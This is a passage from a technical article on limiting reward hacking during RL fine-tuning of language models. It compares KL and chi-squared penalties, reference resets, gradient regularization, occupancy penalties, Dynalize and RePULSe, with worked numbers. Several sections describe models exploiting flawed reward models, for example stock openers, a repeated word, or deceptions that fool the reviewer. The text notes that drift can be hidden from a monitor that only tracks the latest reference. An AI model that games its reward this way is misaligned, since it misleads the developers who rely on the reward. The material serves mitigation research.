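All these results measure the shortfall from the penalised optimum, which is an easier target than the highest reward. Suppose a developer wants to be within 0.01 of the highest reward, and the best reply has probability 0.01 under the reference. The limit on lost reward then requires β = 0.01/4.6, or about 0.002, which is smaller than ε, so the saving disappears. Liu reaches the same conclusion for longer tasks. By contrast, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out that a very strong penalty can make learning trivial, because the reference is already accurate enough without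 any data.

### When the reward itself is wrong

This resembles the trade between variance and bias that Cheng and colleagues found for blending, but not when the reward is wrong. The sample results assume that the true reward is among the functions the learner considers, so more data leads the learner to it. If the reward model has an error that more data doesn't correct, learning faster only gets the learner to the wrong policy sooner.

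Let J now stand for true quality, and let π* maximise the penalised proxy reward. The cost limit then gains a second term:

J(π_best) − J(π*) ≤ β·KL(π_best‖π_ref) + (overrating of π* − overrating of π_best)

Overrating is the average amount by which the proxy exceeds true quality on a policy's responses. Lowering β shrinks the first term but can enlarge the second.

In the three-response example, the proxy scores a rare exploit at 5 and a good response at 1. As β falls, the good response becomes more common, peaking at 21% when β is about 0.9. Lowering β further makes it less common because the exploit takes up more of the probability.

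Two calculations help in choosing β. The cost limit gives a value low enough for learning. For an exploit with reference probability q that scores Δ above the reference's average, the optimal policy's exploit rate is at most q·e^(Δ/β), so keeping the rate below h requires

β ≥ Δ / ln(h/q)

In the example, Δ is 4.9, so keeping the exploit below 1% takes a β of about 2.1. Guaranteeing that the penalty costs at most 0.1 takes a β of 0.04 or less. When the two values are this far apart, no KL penalty will do both jobs, and the developer has to fix the reward or use something else. (Both calculations describe the optimum, which short training may not reach, as the 2026 programming study suggests.)

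### Why reasoning models often train without it

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so even a small divergence per token can add up to a large penalty. If a response diverges by 100 nats in total, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 5. By comparison, the reward for a correct answer is only 2 higher than for a wrong one in *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

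DAPO removes the KL term. A reasoning model can move far from its starting point during training, and the paper argues that this makes the restriction unnecessary. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, and makes several changes to GRPO to keep training stable and efficient. The table gives the score of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after each change.

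| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let rare tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of its response | 42 |
| Skip prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

None of these steps isolates the KL term, so the scores leave open whether removing it helped.

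DAPO loosens GRPO's clipping so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. GRPO compares each token's probability with its value just before the update and stops rewarding increases beyond 20%, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%. This counteracts entropy collapse, in which a model's answers to a prompt become nearly identical and it can learn little from comparing them.

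Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. A token whose probability is multiplied by 1.28 at every update goes from 1% to 85% in 18 updates. DAPO's stabilisers therefore replace the KL penalty's steadying effect but don't keep the model close to its original behaviour.

Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics with and without the KL penalty. When a rule checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 52.1% of test problems without the penalty and 44.2% with it, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 73% without it and about 72% with it. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the larger model solved 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. Dropping the penalty is therefore much safer when a rule checks the answers than when a small language model judges them.

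Teams still differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it for rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing it, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses DAPO as its baseline. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues trained with the default loss of an open software library, which included a KL regulariser from Kimi K2.5. A KL term that compares the model with a recent version of itself only slows the model's change, as clipping does, so it does not act as an anchor.

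### Moving the reference

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argue in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) that removing the penalty makes most sense for base models without fine-tuning. They started from a model that could already reason coherently, and kept a penalty with β = 0.0001 to preserve variety and stability. At that weight, one extra point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty hardly limits how far the model can move from the reference model.

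Even so, they found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss in long training. This may be partly because the k3 estimator pulls too hard on sampled tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference. The formula in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a pull of 10 on a token that has become 100,000 times less likely, even at β = 0.0001.

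The NVIDIA team's remedy, known as ProRL, is to reset the reference. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team copied the current model into the reference and cleared the optimiser's stored information about past gradients. Coding scores dropped sharply when the first stage of training continued without a reset, but scores kept improving after a reset with the same settings. Since the team reset the reference and the optimiser together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

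Over eight stages, average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong tags.

Resets remove the limit on total drift. If every stage trains to its optimum, each one multiplies every response's probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Ackermann and colleagues show that i stages give the same optimal policy as a single stage with a penalty weight of β/i. The table applies this to the three-response example at β = 2.

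| Stages completed | Exploit rate | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 11.3% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 57.4% | 0.63 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 93.1% | 0.33 | 6.2 |

A developer who tracked only the divergence from the latest reference would never see more than 0.63 nats. With enough stages, the model ends up where it would have without a penalty. Anyone who resets the reference should keep a copy of the original, measure the total divergence from it and stop at a fixed limit.

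Resets can still improve quality. In a summarisation test by Ackermann and colleagues, which used a larger reward model for the final evaluation, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made almost no difference (82.5% without, 82.0% with). On a second dataset, they beat the ordinary penalty only for the smallest of three models, and only by half a point.

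### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because long stages let the model settle where the reward is flat. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the reward. For example, a judge might overrate a wrong answer only in one particular format, so a small change to the answer would lose the reward.

Gradient regularization favours flat regions directly, by subtracting γ times the squared length of the gradient from the objective. The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes as the model's parameters change. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the slope is 10 on a narrow peak with curvature 100 and 0.1 on a broad peak with curvature 1, so the squared slopes are 100 and 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes the model away from narrow peaks much harder than from broad ones.

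To apply this method, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to reduce the steepness. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

On school mathematics with the small judge, the larger model scored 67.8% with gradient regularization and no KL penalty, compared with 55.5% with the KL penalty. With the rule-based reward, it scored 75.7% with gradient regularization, slightly higher than without any penalty. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization and 52.8% with the KL penalty. In that test, the same GPT model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so any exploits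 that fooled it would count as wins.

The theory supporting gradient regularization assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits language well. The method also can't correct a flat error. If a reward model overrates every long answer by a similar amount, there is no narrow peak to avoid. Gradient regularization also doesn't limit how much more likely an exploit can become.

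### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty does set such a limit. If training maximises the average reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy is

π*(x) = π_ref(x)·max(0, 1 + (r(x) − μ)/β)

where μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio now grows in proportion to the reward, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For rewards between 0 and R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference. Under a KL penalty, the ratio can approach e^(R/β). The table compares the two penalties on the three-response example.

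| β | Good response, KL | Exploit, KL | Good response, chi-squared | Exploit, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.2% | 1.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 93.1% | 27.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 59.4% | 40.6% |

The chi-squared penalty does so well here because the good response is about a hundred times more common than the exploit under the reference. When the right answer is rare, the penalty limits how often the policy gives it. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.01 under the reference and scores 1, while all others score 0. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy gives the right answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 99.6% under a KL penalty. The chi-squared policy gives it every time only if β is 0.01 or lower.

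Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a chi-squared penalty to handle gaps in preference data. In their example, a safe reply scores 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's responses. Two other replies are so rare that the data may contain neither, and the learner knows only that one scores 1 and the other 0. Suppose each has probability 0.0005 and the learner guesses wrong about which is which. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless reply 96% of the time, while a chi-squared penalty keeps it to about 1%.

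Their method modifies DPO, an algorithm that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by replacing the logarithm of the density ratio w with w + ln w. The added w provides the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm keeps a KL penalty, which prevents any probability from reaching zero, as the derivation requires.

They prove that the trained policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the other policy's average density ratio. The trained policy should therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data lack other responses. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

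### Penalising situations instead of actions

KL and chi-squared penalties usually compare actions, but equal changes in action can have very different consequences, as the trolley in the first section showed. One of its two anchors moves it halfway back to the centre at every step, and the other leaves it where it is. Suppose that both also make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a learned policy adds a push of 0.01 per step. The KL penalty is then 0.005 nats per step for both anchors, or 50 nats over 10,000 steps.

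With the first anchor, the trolley ends up 0.02 units from the centre on average, and its final positions differ from the anchor's by only 0.015 nats. With the second, it ends up 100 units away on average, and its final positions differ from the anchor's by the full 50 nats.

An occupancy penalty measures this second kind of difference. A policy's occupancy is the share of time it spends in each situation, and the penalty grows with the divergence between the two policies' occupancies. A developer usually can't calculate those shares, but can train a classifier to tell the anchor's situations from the learned policy's. With equal numbers of examples from each, the classifier's log odds estimate the log density ratio, which the developer can subtract from the reward.

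This adds little for a single chat response, because the final situation is the complete text, which the ordinary KL penalty already covers. It matters more for robots and for agents that change files or spend money. Rewording a harmless command changes many tokens without affecting the world, but adding one short option to a delete command can destroy someone's data. The developer has to choose which features of a situation the classifier sees, and the estimate is least reliable in the rare situations where a disaster is most likely.

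### Penalising exploits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, penalises specific exploits directly. Every five training steps, a large language model reviews 32 recent responses and their scores for recurring bad behaviour that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, written as a description of the behaviour. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize removes a penalty once sampled responses stop triggering it.

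| | Clinical counselling, final quarter | Creative writing, final quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.84 | 60.8 |

The scores come from external benchmarks. Dynalize's best checkpoint also scored higher on both tasks, so it did more than prevent the late decline. Both runs used the loss with the Kimi regulariser, which did not prevent reward hacking on its own. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

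The method works best on common exploits because it accepts a new penalty only if the behaviour appears under at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. A behaviour that occurs independently in 10% of responses meets this condition in 84% of reviews, compared with only 4% for one that occurs in 1% of responses. The reviewing model also has to recognise the behaviour as bad, so a deception that fools both the reviewer and the reward model would go unpenalised.

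### Searching for rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with rare failures, even when the reward model gives them low scores, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only after sampling it. With 512 responses per update, a one-in-a-million output appears about once in 2,000 updates.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, which trains a second language model to look for undesirable outputs. The second model's target distribution multiplies each output's current probability under the main model by a factor that grows as the output's reward falls. If a one-in-a-million output scores 10 points below the rest and the factor is e^(−reward), it makes up 2.2% of the target. RePULSe then trains the main model to make the outputs found this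 way less likely, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

The first test used a small model that completed "This man is a" with only two tokens, so the exact probability of a swear word could be calculated. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward. Each RePULSe update takes about twice as much computation, so the comparison gave RePULSe half as many updates.

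RePULSe can find a failure only if the reward model scores it low. An exploit scores high by definition, so the search would miss it. RePULSe therefore complements a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference, and a developer can use both in the same training run.

### Choosing a method

| Reward | Trust in the reference | Cost of a failure | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the true outcome | Any | Low | No KL penalty; use clipping and the other stabilisers, and test older skills |
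| A program checks the outcome but may have loopholes | High | Moderate | Close known loopholes, keep a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, and count exploits |
| Reward model or judge | High | Low | KL penalty or gradient regularization, with Dynalize for common exploits; choose the checkpoint with an independent judge |
| Reward model or judge | Low | Low | Weak penalty or resets, with a budget for total drift and frequent checks |
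| Reward model or judge | High | High | Chi-squared penalty towards a fixed reference, without resets; add RePULSe if the reward model scores the failure low |
| Reward model or judge | Low | High | Improve the reference first, because a tighter penalty preserves its faults |
| Any, for a robot or agent that can do lasting damage | High | High | Occupancy penalty during training in simulation, and a limit or fallback that stays active in use |
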